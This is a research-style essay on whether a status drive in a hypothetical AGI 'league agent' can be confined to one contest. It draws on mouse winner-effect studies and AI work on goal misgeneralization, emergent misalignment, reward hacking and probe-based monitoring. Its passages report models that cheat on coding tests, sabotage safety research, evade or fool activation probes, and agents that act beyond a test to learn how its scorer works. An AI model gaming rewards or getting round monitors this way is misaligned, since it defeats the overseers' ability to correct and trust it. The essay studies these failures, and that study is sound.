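Fuxjager and Marler (2009), in *How and why the winner effect forms*, had some males win in unfamiliar cages, and those males didn't develop a full winner effect. Rieger and colleagues add that these males' fighting ability was no different from that of inexperienced residents. The males also differed in their hormones and brains. Fuxjager, Forbes-Lorman and colleagues (2010), in *Winning territorial disputes selectively enhances androgen sensitivity in neural pathways*, looked at androgen receptors, the proteins through which testosterone acts on cells.

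| | After wins at home | After wins in an unfamiliar cage |
|---|---|---|
| Success in later fights | Rises | No full winner effect |
| Testosterone after the fight | Brief surge | No surge |
| Androgen receptors in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, an area involved in aggression | Increase | Increase |
| Androgen receptors in the nucleus accumbens and ventral tegmental area, which are involved in reward | Increase | No increase |

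Fuxjager, Trainor and Marler (2017), in *What can animal research tell us about the link between androgens and social competition*, suggest how these results are connected. A win at home leads to a surge of testosterone, which peaks about 45 minutes after the fight. The surge and the extra receptors make the male more likely to win again, and the next home win repeats the process. In an unfamiliar cage, there is no surge, so the process doesn't start.

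The white-footed mouse, a close relative that is promiscuous and less territorial, normally has neither the surge nor a full winner effect. But when researchers injected them with testosterone after each win, a winner effect appeared, so a single chemical signal can determine whether wins have a lasting effect.

This looks like the kind of gate a designer of the league agent would want, but it controls whether a victory changes the mouse, not whether the mouse responds to rank. A male that wins at home still has the changes in his brain when he leaves, and the table compares males by where they won, not by where they fight next. *Are testosterone pulses a physiological mechanism for expanding activity beyond territories?* considers whether the surges might even push a male's activity past his own boundary.

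The mouse also has an easier boundary to recognise than the agent does. It can tell its own cage from a strange one by familiarity, and it is unlikely to learn to class a strange cage as a kind of home. The agent has to recognise the league, an abstract category whose boundary it keeps revising.

Testosterone may not be a reliable sign of victory either. Hirschenhauser and colleagues cite guinea pigs in which resident males had a larger testosterone response than intruders, whether they won or lost, and consider the hormone's role in the winner effect unclear. In that species, the response seems to reflect being challenged at home more than winning.

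A small study of athletes suggests that location can affect people too. Carré (2009) compared two wins by the same team over the same opponent at the same time of day, 5–3 away and 4–3 at home. The players' testosterone rose after the home win but not after the away win. With only two games, some other difference between them could explain the result, and a rise in testosterone doesn't measure how much the players cared about winning. Fuxjager and colleagues also note that testosterone can rise after competitions that involve no fighting, including contests for money. So the human response covers many kinds of contest, but that doesn't mean it spread from one kind to the others.

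### What does the winner find rewarding?

A mouse can't report what it enjoys, so researchers watch where it goes and what it will work for. In a place-preference test, an animal has an experience in one compartment, and researchers later measure whether it prefers that compartment. Rieger and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by Martínez and others in which mice came to prefer a compartment they had at first liked less after defeating a submissive opponent there. In older experiments, mice learned which arm of a T-shaped maze held a submissive male, and ran faster towards it for the chance to defeat him.

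If defeating a rival is rewarding, the critic's learning rule would produce this result. The compartment gains learned value because the victory happened there, just as the cupboard door gains value from food. The result also complicates the interpretation of the California mouse findings, because a test compartment, like a strange cage, is not the mouse's home. Wins away from home may be rewarding even if they produce no winner effect. The comparison is only suggestive, since the experiments used different kinds of mice and measured different things, but it is a reason not to assume that the reward is confined to one setting just because the behaviour is.

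These animals may like something other than winning. Green anole lizards came to prefer a place where they had displayed aggressively at their own reflection, even though a reflection never submits. In male cichlid fish and quail, androgens normally rise after a contest but not after a fight with a mirror, perhaps because the animals perceive that fight as a draw, though other researchers have questioned that interpretation. If the lizards enjoyed the fight itself, a place preference may reveal a taste for aggression and little about status.

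Dopamine is more direct evidence about the reward system, though it still doesn't measure reward directly. It rises in a rodent's nucleus accumbens during and after a fight, and drugs that block its receptors there weaken the reinforcing effect of fighting. In one experiment that Fuxjager and colleagues describe, rats fought at the same hour on ten consecutive days. On the eleventh day there was no fight, but their dopamine still rose at the usual time. The response had become tied to a time of day, which has nothing to do with rank. A league agent might likewise come to anticipate judging day.

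The receptor changes in the California mouse are perhaps the closest thing to evidence that a reward for winning can stay in one place. Rieger and colleagues speculate that extra androgen receptors in the reward areas make fighting more rewarding, and these receptors increase only after home wins. But the mouse keeps the receptors when it goes somewhere else, so fights everywhere might become more rewarding to a home winner, unless the lack of a testosterone surge away from home leaves the receptors with too little to respond to. Fuxjager and colleagues write that nobody yet knows whether the rewarding effects of testosterone explain the improvement at home, in animals or in people.

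The effects of testosterone on reward also vary widely. Some species have few androgen receptors in the reward areas, and in one strain of rat, testosterone didn't increase the motivation to fight. Male California mice without sexual experience come to prefer a place where they received testosterone, but pair-bonded males don't. A male's history therefore changes what he finds rewarding, which suggests that the third condition of a binding, that it should hold however much the agent learns, may be hard to meet.

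A more direct test would let one group of mice win only at home and another group win only in a strange cage. Researchers could then measure how hard each mouse works for access to a rival, both at home and somewhere new. If home winners worked harder than inexperienced mice at home but no harder elsewhere, this would suggest that the change in reward was specific to the place where they had won. Greater confidence of winning at home could also explain that result, so the experimenters would need to equalise the animals' chances of winning in both places.

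### Does winning satisfy the drive or feed it?

If the status drive faded after enough wins, as hunger fades after a meal, a league agent would be content for a while and have less reason to look for rank elsewhere. But no factor in Byrnes's formula for the compassion/spite circuit, r = g · f · a · p, falls merely because the agent has already received a lot of reward.

In animals, the first few wins seem to increase the desire for more. The more fights a male California mouse has won, the more likely he is to win the next, a pattern called the winner effect. Rieger and colleagues report that winners attack sooner and are more likely to seek out more fights. In Syrian hamsters, repeated wins are associated with an increase in cells that contain an enzyme needed to make dopamine, including in the nucleus accumbens. California mice that receive a dopamine blocker after winning still fight,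 but they don't develop a strong winner effect.

Testosterone may add to this cycle. Hamsters will dose themselves with testosterone and related steroids, even when the dose goes directly into the brain. If winning releases a substance that animals choose to take, the desire to win may resemble a drug habit more than hunger. But white-footed mice don't have the testosterone surge after winning, so even close relatives differ in whether winning is self-reinforcing.

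This evidence has the same weakness as the tube experiments. A mouse that has just won three easy fights has good reason to expect to win a fourth, so it may seek out rivals because P(win) has risen, with *R* unchanged. Three staged wins over weaker opponents are also weak evidence about an animal that has been dominant for months, and even weaker evidence about a person at the height of a career.

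A drive for status can grow stronger without spreading to other domains. Fuxjager and colleagues suggest that winning at home makes a male more attached to his territory and more determined to drive out intruders. By analogy, a league agent could want each weekly prize more than the last and still have no interest in online followers. The greater risk is that the judges meet only once a week. If the agent's appetite for approval grows while the supply stays fixed, anything outside the league that produces even a weak version of the reward becomes more attractive on the other six days.

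Losing could also lead the agent to seek status outside the league. After a male cricket retreats from a fight, he tends to avoid other males. Rieger and colleagues report that this reluctance vanished completely after the loser flew, but not after experimenters tumbled him in a tube. They think the reset is useful in nature because a cricket that has flown somewhere else may meet rivals he can beat. A league agent that kept finishing last might similarly lose interest in the table and start competing over chemistry. If its status drive had moved too, the binding would have failed in both directions, because the agent would have stopped seeking status in the league and started seeking it elsewhere. But the cricket may have wanted to win all along and avoided other males because he expected to lose, in which case flying changed his expectations and not his drive.

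## Do trained AI systems keep a narrow reward narrow?

Researchers can write an AI agent's reward as a line of code, whereas they can't choose exactly what a mouse finds rewarding. They can then test the agent in situations that the code doesn't refer to.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment of this kind. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10 and everything else gave 0. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The agent was as skilful as before but pursued the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralization.

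The reward code was correct throughout. But reaching the coin and reaching the end had always happened together, so the agent earned the same reward whichever one it pursued, just as a judge's smile could mean either admiration or enjoyment. When just 2% of the training levels had a coin in a random place, the agent pursued the coin far more reliably. In a repeat of the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

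### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Language models, which learn to predict text before developers train them as assistants, can generalize a lesson much further. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further on a small set of examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting on aims the developers would reject.

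Betley and colleagues also tried two other sets of examples, one that paired the same requests with secure code and one in which the user asked for the insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither seemed to make the model broadly misaligned. They explained that slipping insecure code to an unsuspecting user implies bad intentions in a way that writing it for a teacher doesn't. If so, the spread depended on both the behaviour and what it implied about the assistant.

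Later experiments found the same effect with other material. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. More than 40% of its answers were then misaligned, compared with fewer than 5% before. The misalignment spread well beyond the training topics, but it was most common on questions about safety and harm, which most resembled the training examples, and less common on everyday personal advice.

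These percentages depend partly on how researchers grade the answers, usually with another language model. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, graded the same answers in several reasonable ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a model on harmless but unusual material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A rate of a few per cent may therefore come from the grading or from fine-tuning on anything odd, but a rate of 40% is much harder to explain in these ways.

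### Why is the narrow lesson harder to learn?

A model trained only on bad medical advice tends to learn something broader, even though it could learn to give bad advice about medicine alone. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. Their earlier account, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes the main experiments.

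The researchers first trained a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, and it became broadly misaligned. Then they mixed in good advice on other subjects, roughly as the league's designer would add wins elsewhere with the label 0. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. When they diluted the bad advice enough to prevent this, the model also hardly learned to give bad medical advice.

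What worked was a penalty for changing anything outside medicine. In training, the model minimised

*L* = *L*(medical) + λ*D*,

where *L*(medical) is its error in reproducing the bad medical advice. *D* is the KL divergence, a measure of how far its answers on other subjects had moved from those of the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

| Training | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
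|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | About 60% | About 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice on other subjects | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the penalty | Up to 65% | 0% |

A model can therefore learn a narrow lesson, but the narrow solution was unstable. When the researchers removed the penalty and kept training, the model became generally misaligned again. The general solution also fitted the medical examples better, needed a smaller change to the model and was more robust to random disturbances.

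Surprisingly, a model that misbehaves everywhere does better on medical questions than one that misbehaves only on them. One of the researchers suggested that a narrow model has to check whether a question is medical before it gives a bad answer, and has a large error when the check fails. The training error for each answer is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the answer in the training data. For example, if a general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.8, its average error is 0.22. A narrow model might give it 0.95 when the check works, but 0.01 in the one case in twenty when the check fails. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at about 0.90, but its average error is also higher, at 0.28. A reader objected that models are surely very good at recognising medical questions. The researcher hadn't yet tested the explanation.

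The reversion is a problem for a binding, which has to last as long as the agent keeps learning. The medical examples contained no instruction to misbehave elsewhere, yet training on them was enough to undo the restriction once the penalty was gone. If a status drive behaved the same way, the designer would have to continue the corrections from outside the league for as long as the agent was learning inside it.

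The narrow and broad behaviours may also depend on the same internal mechanisms. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) identified a small set of directions in the internal activity of one 14-billion-parameter model. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to 0.0%, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. But blocking the identified directions also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training was supposed to teach. A designer who tried to remove an agent's general interest in rank might likewise remove its interest in the league.

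### Confined, but to what?

Mixing harmless examples into training can confine a bad behaviour, but not necessarily to the situations a designer would choose. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, which involves fish but has little to do with poisoned food, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. None were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip.

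They found the same pattern with a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, under 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned. When the researchers asked it to format its answers like code, 25% were misaligned. With the same formatting request, the rate was still 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code.

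Good examples were more effective after the bad ones than alongside them. When GPT-4o trained on the insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, its misalignment rate with the code formatting fell to 0.41%. Harmless training was less effective in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), where a round of it reduced a model's misalignment score only from about 71 to about 41.

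This is some of the most encouraging evidence for the league's designer, because it means training can make a behaviour common in one kind of situation and almost absent elsewhere. But the model tied the behaviour to whatever cues the bad examples shared. An agent trained this way might show no interest in rank on standard tests but become competitive when the chemists put their results in a table.

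### When the training uses reward

In the experiments on language models so far, the model learned by copying examples. A status drive would work through reward, so a November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic is more relevant. They used RL to train models on coding tasks where the models could get the reward without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. Jose and Stastny (2026) report in *Shallow Beliefs* that models that learned to cheat this way also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage AI safety research.

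MacDiarmid and colleagues greatly reduced the spread by telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still cheated but didn't become broadly misaligned. This technique, called inoculation prompting, resembles Betley and colleagues' version in which a teacher asks for the insecure code. In both, the behaviour stays the same but no longer implies bad intentions.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 coding problems whose faulty tests it could pass only by cheating, and graded each trained model on ten measures of misalignment. The models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on average, but those that cheated under instructions allowing it scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

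Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the spread by training the model, before RL, on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning, but after RL it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than without the documents. A second set of documents linked reward hacking to a preference for judging actions by their consequences, and the model adopted that preference once it had learned to cheat. They conclude that such documents can create a new association but do not easily break an old one. A designer who taught an agent that rank in the league has nothing to do with other kinds of rank would probably be trying to break an old association, so the agent might agree when asked and still generalize as before.

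Inoculation also has weaknesses. Dubiński and colleagues retested a GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code requested for legitimate purposes. It seemed aligned on standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question came with a similar classroom explanation. In other experiments, instructions that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt sometimes triggered the bad behaviour, apparently because the wording was similar.

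Two other groups found less spread than Anthropic did. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the study at the UK's AI Security Institute with four open models. Most of the models learned to cheat, but the effects on their other behavior were inconsistent. Average misalignment in the affected runs was mostly between 4% and 13%, and much of it came from one test in which the model could frame a colleague. The results on inoculation were unclear. In a discussion of the work, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

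In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, without telling them beforehand that cheating was possible. Both learned to cheat and did so in some unfamiliar tasks, especially those that resembled the training tasks, but they didn't become misaligned in other ways. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models probably learned a set of useful tricks and only a slight preference for using them. A league agent that learned this way would use its methods of winning in other contests but would gain little desire to win them.

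An agent can also act far outside its task even if its aims haven't spread. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined OpenAI agents that had acted well beyond a test they were taking. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents' main aim was to understand how the test's scorer worked. On that reading, they resemble the league agent that seeks followers only to influence the scoring.

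### Does imitation explain the spread?

Byrnes doesn't think language models are a good guide to brain-like AGI. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he argues that language models sometimes act as if they had Approval Reward because they get much of their behaviour by imitating people. A brain-like AGI would have Approval Reward only if its programmers built it in.

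Imitation could explain broad misalignment too. Human writing contains many characters who are malicious in several ways, so a model that imitates them may have learned their traits together. Training it to show one trait would then bring out the others. Nadaf's results fit this explanation, because the structure behind the misalignment was already in the model before the fine-tuning. But Nadaf extracted that structure from a model that had been trained as an assistant, so it may not have come from human writing.

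*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the amount of misaligned material in a model's first stage of training. For a task that was hard to learn, more of this material made later misalignment spread further, and the ratio of spread to the change in the task itself rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. For an easy task, it made little difference.

The best reply to Byrnes is that the CoinRun agent had nobody to imitate. It learned from pixels and a reward, using an actor and a critic as brain-like AGI would, and still acquired the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games. One agent was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys, and trained in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it routinely collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Another learned to find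 a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its reward had never favoured colour over shape, so the preference came from the way it learned.

This reply shows that a correct reward can produce the wrong goal without any imitation, but it doesn't show that the goal will be broad. Running to the right is no broader an aim than fetching a coin. The agents had also stopped learning by the time of the test. A brain-like AGI would keep learning, and its critic would lower the value of useless keys when they brought no reward. Finally, the reward in these games came from fixed code, so nothing in the experiments corresponds to upstream generalization.

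Yudelson and Ivanov's results give Byrnes some support. Both of their models became broadly misaligned when they learned by copying bad examples, but not when they learned to cheat through reward. Jose and Stastny did get broad misalignment from reward, though their instructions described ways to cheat. The most dramatic cases of spread seem to depend at least partly on what language models absorbed from human writing. A brain-like AGI might absorb something similar by living among people. If everyone it met who cared about one ranking also cared about several others, it could learn to treat those interests as belonging together.

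### An experiment with status

None of these studies trained a status drive. Researchers could test one by rewarding an agent for its rank in one game, then measuring how much it would give up for a higher rank in games where rank had never been rewarded.

Suppose five agents play the first game repeatedly, and the one in place *k* receives a reward of (5 − *k*)/4, so first place gets 1 and last place gets 0. Each agent also plays a second game alone, where the reward is the number of points it collects. This teaches the agents to value points but nothing about rivals. A comparison group has the same training, except that its reward in the first game depends on points instead of place.

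The researchers then stop all learning and introduce new games, each with points and a table of results. Sometimes the agent must choose between two certain outcomes. In the first, it gets 10 points and its rival gets 12. In the second, it gets 9 and its rival gets 5. An agent that cares only about points will choose the first, while one that cares enough about rank will give up a point to finish ahead. If the agents rewarded for rank choose the second outcome more often than the comparison group does, their interest in rank has probably spread to the new games. Greater confidence could explain the result with the mice, but it can't explain this choice because both outcomes are certain.

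Several variations would connect the result to the other evidence. The researchers could make the new tables look less and less like the original, to test whether the agents respond to rank or only to a familiar display. They could add a few training games in which rank earns nothing, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coins, and see how many it takes to stop the spread. Repeating the experiment with a language model would test how much the result depends on imitation. Each version would need several training runs, because results varied so much between runs in the studies of reward hacking.

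If the researchers let the agents resume learning in the new games, with rewards only for points, a learned value for rank should fade. To test for upstream generalization, they would have to replace the fixed reward formula with a short-term predictor trained on an audience's reactions to the first game. They could then read the predictor's output while the agent played other games. If the output rose when the agent took first place in a game with no audience, the reward itself would have spread, even if the agent's choices hadn't changed yet.

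## What could a designer do to keep the drive inside the contest?

A designer can change the reward code, the examples the agent learns from, or the way the code reads the agent's concepts. Byrnes has discussed three options: choosing whose approval counts, labeling concepts inside the world model, and stopping some of the learning at a chosen time. Four more are ordinary techniques that nobody seems to have proposed for confining a status drive: a switch on the reward, a reward for table position, contrast cases from other contests, and a cap.

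### Choose whose approval counts

In Byrnes's formula, r = g · f · a · p, the gate g opens for any person. A designer could replace it with a gate J that is 1 only when a video classifier recognises one of the league's judges, so a follower's praise would produce no reward directly. The designer could also keep the friend/enemy setting f positive at all times, as Byrnes suggests in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. This would remove spite, so the agent would never enjoy the distress of a judge who had marked it down. But Byrnes warns that leaving out a major emotion might make the agent worse at reading other people's feelings.

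Byrnes thinks the classifier is straightforward to build, but it selects people rather than contests, so a judge who praises the agent's chemistry also opens the gate. The classifier also gives the designer little control over how the agent wins approval. Byrnes expects an AGI to learn to come across as honest more easily than it learns honesty, because other people react immediately to how it comes across. The result would be a conventional status drive in an agent willing to lie and cheat for approval. The league's designer does want a status drive, but the agent would probably learn to make proofs look insightful before it learned to have insights. The proof checker can reject an invalid proof, but not a routine proof that the agent presents as a deep one.

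The classifier acts on the person-first route to pride, which begins with the people an agent admires. It has less influence over the desire-first route, which begins with what the agent enjoys. Byrnes suggests two mechanisms for this route. The first works through the arousal factor (a), because people who often talk about something exciting become exciting themselves, so their approval counts for more. The second is a kind of cross-talk, in which a person's own enthusiasm gets mixed into their thoughts about someone else. Byrnes used to explain this as a mistaken belief that others share one's tastes, which a clever AGI would soon correct. He now leans towards an explanation that involves no mistake, so the effect would be more likely to last.

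He generally prefers the desire-first route for AGI. An agent with an innate dislike of confusion might come to take pride in being honest and clear, which is how he explains his own scruples about honesty. In the league, such an agent would want its proofs to be clear, not just look clear. But it would take just as much pride in thinking clearly among the chemists. The designer would therefore gain some control over how the agent wins approval, at the expense of some control over where it seeks approval.

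The agent could also stop caring about impressing the judges. Byrnes has suggested that when someone will admire you whatever you do, dealing with them stops feeling important, so arousal falls and you look for somebody else to impress. The designer would want judges the agent could still disappoint.

### Put a switch on the reward

The designer could multiply the status reward by a switch, S, which is 1 while an official judging session is running and 0 otherwise. Fixed code can set S from the league's calendar and server, so the switch doesn't depend on the agent's concepts and can't broaden with them. If the league merges with a rival, the designer can decide whether the switch covers the new competition.

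The switch blocks reward but not the anticipation of later reward. Suppose γ is 0.95 per day and a guaranteed win worth 1 is five days away. The win's value today is γ⁴, or about 0.81, even though S is 0. This anticipation keeps the agent working through the week. It also gives value to anything that helps the agent win, including followers who pass on useful lemmas.

However, useless attachments should fade. Compliments outside a session bring no status reward, so the critic learns to assign them no value unless they help in the league. This applies even to kinds of praise the designer never thought of.

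But the switch limits when the agent can be rewarded, not which thoughts can be rewarded. If the agent pictures its followers' delight during a judging session, S is 1 and the thought can produce reward. For the rest of the week, the agent gets no reward for picturing a judge's admiration, so it would lose the daily pride that could keep it working on a long proof.

### Reward the table position

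A reward for position needs no judgement about anyone's feelings. With N entrants and the agent in place k, the reward could be

r = (N − k)/(N − 1).

In a league of 20, second place earns about 0.95 and fifth place about 0.79. An agent that expected to stay second but finished fifth would get 0.16 less than it predicted, and in that sense the drop would be painful.

Byrnes has ideas for installing several kinds of goal in a brain-like AGI: simple or concrete concepts, goals that an immediate ground truth can check, and goals related to people's feelings. Position in the league table clearly qualifies, and the judges' regard may qualify as a feeling. "Esteem in this league and nowhere else" is harder to fit into these categories, because the exclusion isn't a feeling and no instrument can check it.

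The drawback of the clear label is that the agent now wants a score, and would be just as pleased to top a leaderboard that nobody read. It would care whether the judges found a proof ugly only if that affected its score. Byrnes discusses such goals as ones that a "ruthless" optimiser would pursue, with no pride or honesty to restrain it. Even with a correct reward, an agent may also learn a different goal from the intended one, as the CoinRun agent did.

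### Train on wins that earn nothing

If the drive depends on a short-term predictor, the designer can train the predictor on contrast cases by labeling wins in other contests 0. In the toy predictor, training on a hundred such drawing wins almost eliminated the response to drawing.

The evidence from trained systems is mixed. Adding a few training levels with randomly placed coins did much to correct the CoinRun agent. But in experiments by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, adding good advice on other subjects to the training data did not confine the model's bad advice to medicine.

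The cases should separate the features that usually occur together in the league. Suppose the designer lists four: the judges, the subject, the ranking table and the weekly timing. Besides the league's own combination, there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 others, such as the same judges marking chemistry, or mathematics with no table. With ten features there are 1,023. The predictor can generalise from some combinations to others, so the designer needn't stage them all. But the designer can't rely on the training to cover a feature that was never varied, or a prize that doesn't exist yet.

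Too many contrast cases can also teach the predictor never to respond. If league wins make up one example in a hundred, a predictor that never responds is right 99% of the time. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small classifiers to detect 512 chosen words from a language model's internal activity. The classifiers achieved a low error by always predicting that a word was absent. Balancing the training between common and rare outcomes fixed this.

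Contrast cases are also limited because they label only events, and the designer needs to label thoughts too. The drive should respond when the agent pictures a judge at home admiring its proof, but not when it pictures a prize committee doing so. Camera footage would be the same in both cases, so the designer's code would have to read the world model to tell these thoughts apart.

### Read the league from inside the world model

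Byrnes considers three ways to connect code to an AGI's concepts of emotions. The AGI might have emotions of its own and learn to recognise them in others, as in his account of the brain. Programmers might instead let it observe people, perhaps on YouTube, and then find and label the concepts it formed. Or they might write the concepts by hand. He suspects that writing them by hand is incoherent, because the hard part is connecting each concept to everything else, which the agent has to learn to do. He leans towards finding and labeling, although the updating dilemma worries him. For the league, programmers would look for a pattern of activity that tracked the agent's standing and reward the agent when that pattern appeared.

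The usual tool for finding such patterns is a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity. A linear probe computes

z = w · h + b,

where h is a list of activity levels, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A positive z indicates that the concept is present.

Several groups have recently used probes to train language models. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma-3-12B to correct or retract its own false claims, using probes to score each attempt. The full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors unaided. Most of the rest came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it.

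During training, the probes read activity in a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained could change that activity only by writing different text. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning to correct errors was easier for the model than evading the probe, but they think this could change with further optimisation.

A probe can also find a pattern that the network doesn't use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) showed that ordinary regression probes give too much weight to small variations in activity that happen to correlate with the target. When the researchers penalised large weights, altering the patterns the probes found had more of the expected effect, although too strong a penalty made the probes worse again. A league probe might similarly detect something that merely accompanies good results.

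#### Does the probe keep working?

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, froze the probes and then updated the models. The study measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random example of the concept above a random counterexample, so guessing gives 0.5. After fine-tuning, AUC had fallen by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and was below 0.70 in 13.75% of cases. The results varied widely by concept. Across all the updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detected private information and 8% for probes that detected whether a model would refuse a request.

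Dingeto found a faster decline, with probes performing close to chance after 1,500 further training steps. But *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports in its title that probes can carry over to a successor model even though its internal representation has rotated. A league designer couldn't assume either result without testing the agent.

When a probe fails, the information it was reading is often still present in the model's activity. Dingeto compared the old and new activity for the same inputs, fitted a simple map from one to the other, and restored the probes in all nine cases without labels. Duan repaired all 111 failures in a targeted test with a similar realignment. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) instead describes activity relative to a set of reference examples. One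 version of this method substantially reduced the decline in probe performance, but another worsened it in the larger of two models.

These repairs help when the pattern for the league moves but keeps its meaning, but not when the concept broadens. Suppose the designer of the toy predictor has stored the original examples, league wins with label 1 and drawing wins with label 0. After the agent learns about research prizes, the designer refits the weights to those examples. Weights of 0 and 1 still fit them perfectly, so the predictor still responds to a research prize with 1. The designer would need an example about research prizes to find the error.

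Dingeto proposes training the model and its readers together, so that chosen content stays readable as the model learns. In a small language model, new probes detected that content with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00, versus 0.77 to 0.80 without the extra training, and the model predicted text only slightly worse. A designer could require the agent's world model to keep "this is the league" readable in the same way. This is one of the more promising ways to meet the third condition of a binding, because it shapes the concept while the agent is learning. But someone has to keep supplying correct labels, including for contests that didn't exist at the start.

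#### What happens when the probe becomes a target?

Rewarding an agent for a probe's output gives it a reason to produce that output by any means. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers took models that complied with harmful requests and trained them to move their internal activity to the harmless side of a probe's boundary. With a frozen probe, the models met the training target perfectly, but their harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers kept refitting the probe to the same labeled examples during training, harmfulness fell substantially. In a separate experiment, training with refitted probes raised a model's honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. Newly trained probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty afterwards.

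Even after improving, the models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. More often, they reinterpreted the request or produced garbled text. One model, asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, took "bomb" to mean a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. A league agent might similarly satisfy its probe by coming to think of the chemists' praise as a sort of league result. The designer would then have caused the drift that the probe was meant to prevent.

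The effect also depends on how the probe is used in training. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used a probe to choose which of a model's answers the model should learn to prefer, and the probe remained accurate, with an AUC of about 0.98. When they instead adjusted the model's activity directly to lower the probe's score, the AUC was 0.94 to 0.96, compared with 0.97 after ordinary training. They ran each experiment only once, on a model with a billion parameters, so these small differences may not replicate. A reward in brain-like AGI would be more like the first method, since it affects which thoughts and actions the agent chooses, while the world model learns facts separately.

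However, if an agent can choose its thoughts, the easiest way for it to activate the concept "I am first in the league" is to imagine being first. A probe would have to distinguish what the agent believes from what it is imagining, and none of these experiments tested whether one can.

### Stop the predictor's learning at a chosen time

Once the predictor distinguishes the league from other contests, the designer could set its learning rate, η, to zero, as Byrnes thinks happens in an imprinted gosling. If the designer froze the toy predictor after only league wins, it would keep responding to drawing wins at half strength. But if the designer waited too long, the predictor might learn that a joke pleases the judges as reliably as a good proof.

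There may be no good moment to stop the updates. Byrnes considers a similar plan for honesty, in which an AGI first learns to win approval by good means and the programmers stop the updates before it discovers deceptive ones. He doubts that it would discover the good means first. The league could have the same problem, because a joke gets a smile within seconds while a judge may take an hour to appreciate a proof, so the AGI might learn to win approval with jokes first.

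Stopping also leads to one side of the updating dilemma, since the agent's concepts keep changing. A designer could avoid this by freezing a copy of the whole world model and connecting the predictor to the copy, much as Prasad and colleagues did with their probes. The copy's concept of the league would never broaden, but the copy would contain no information about later prizes or proof techniques, so its response to them could be almost arbitrary. It also wouldn't have access to the live agent's thoughts, so the agent would again get no reward for picturing a judge at home.

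The critic would keep learning anyway, and the agent might eventually edit the frozen parts itself. Byrnes expects an AGI to want to keep the motivations he proposes, if they work at all, but says he hasn't thought about this carefully.

### Cap the reward

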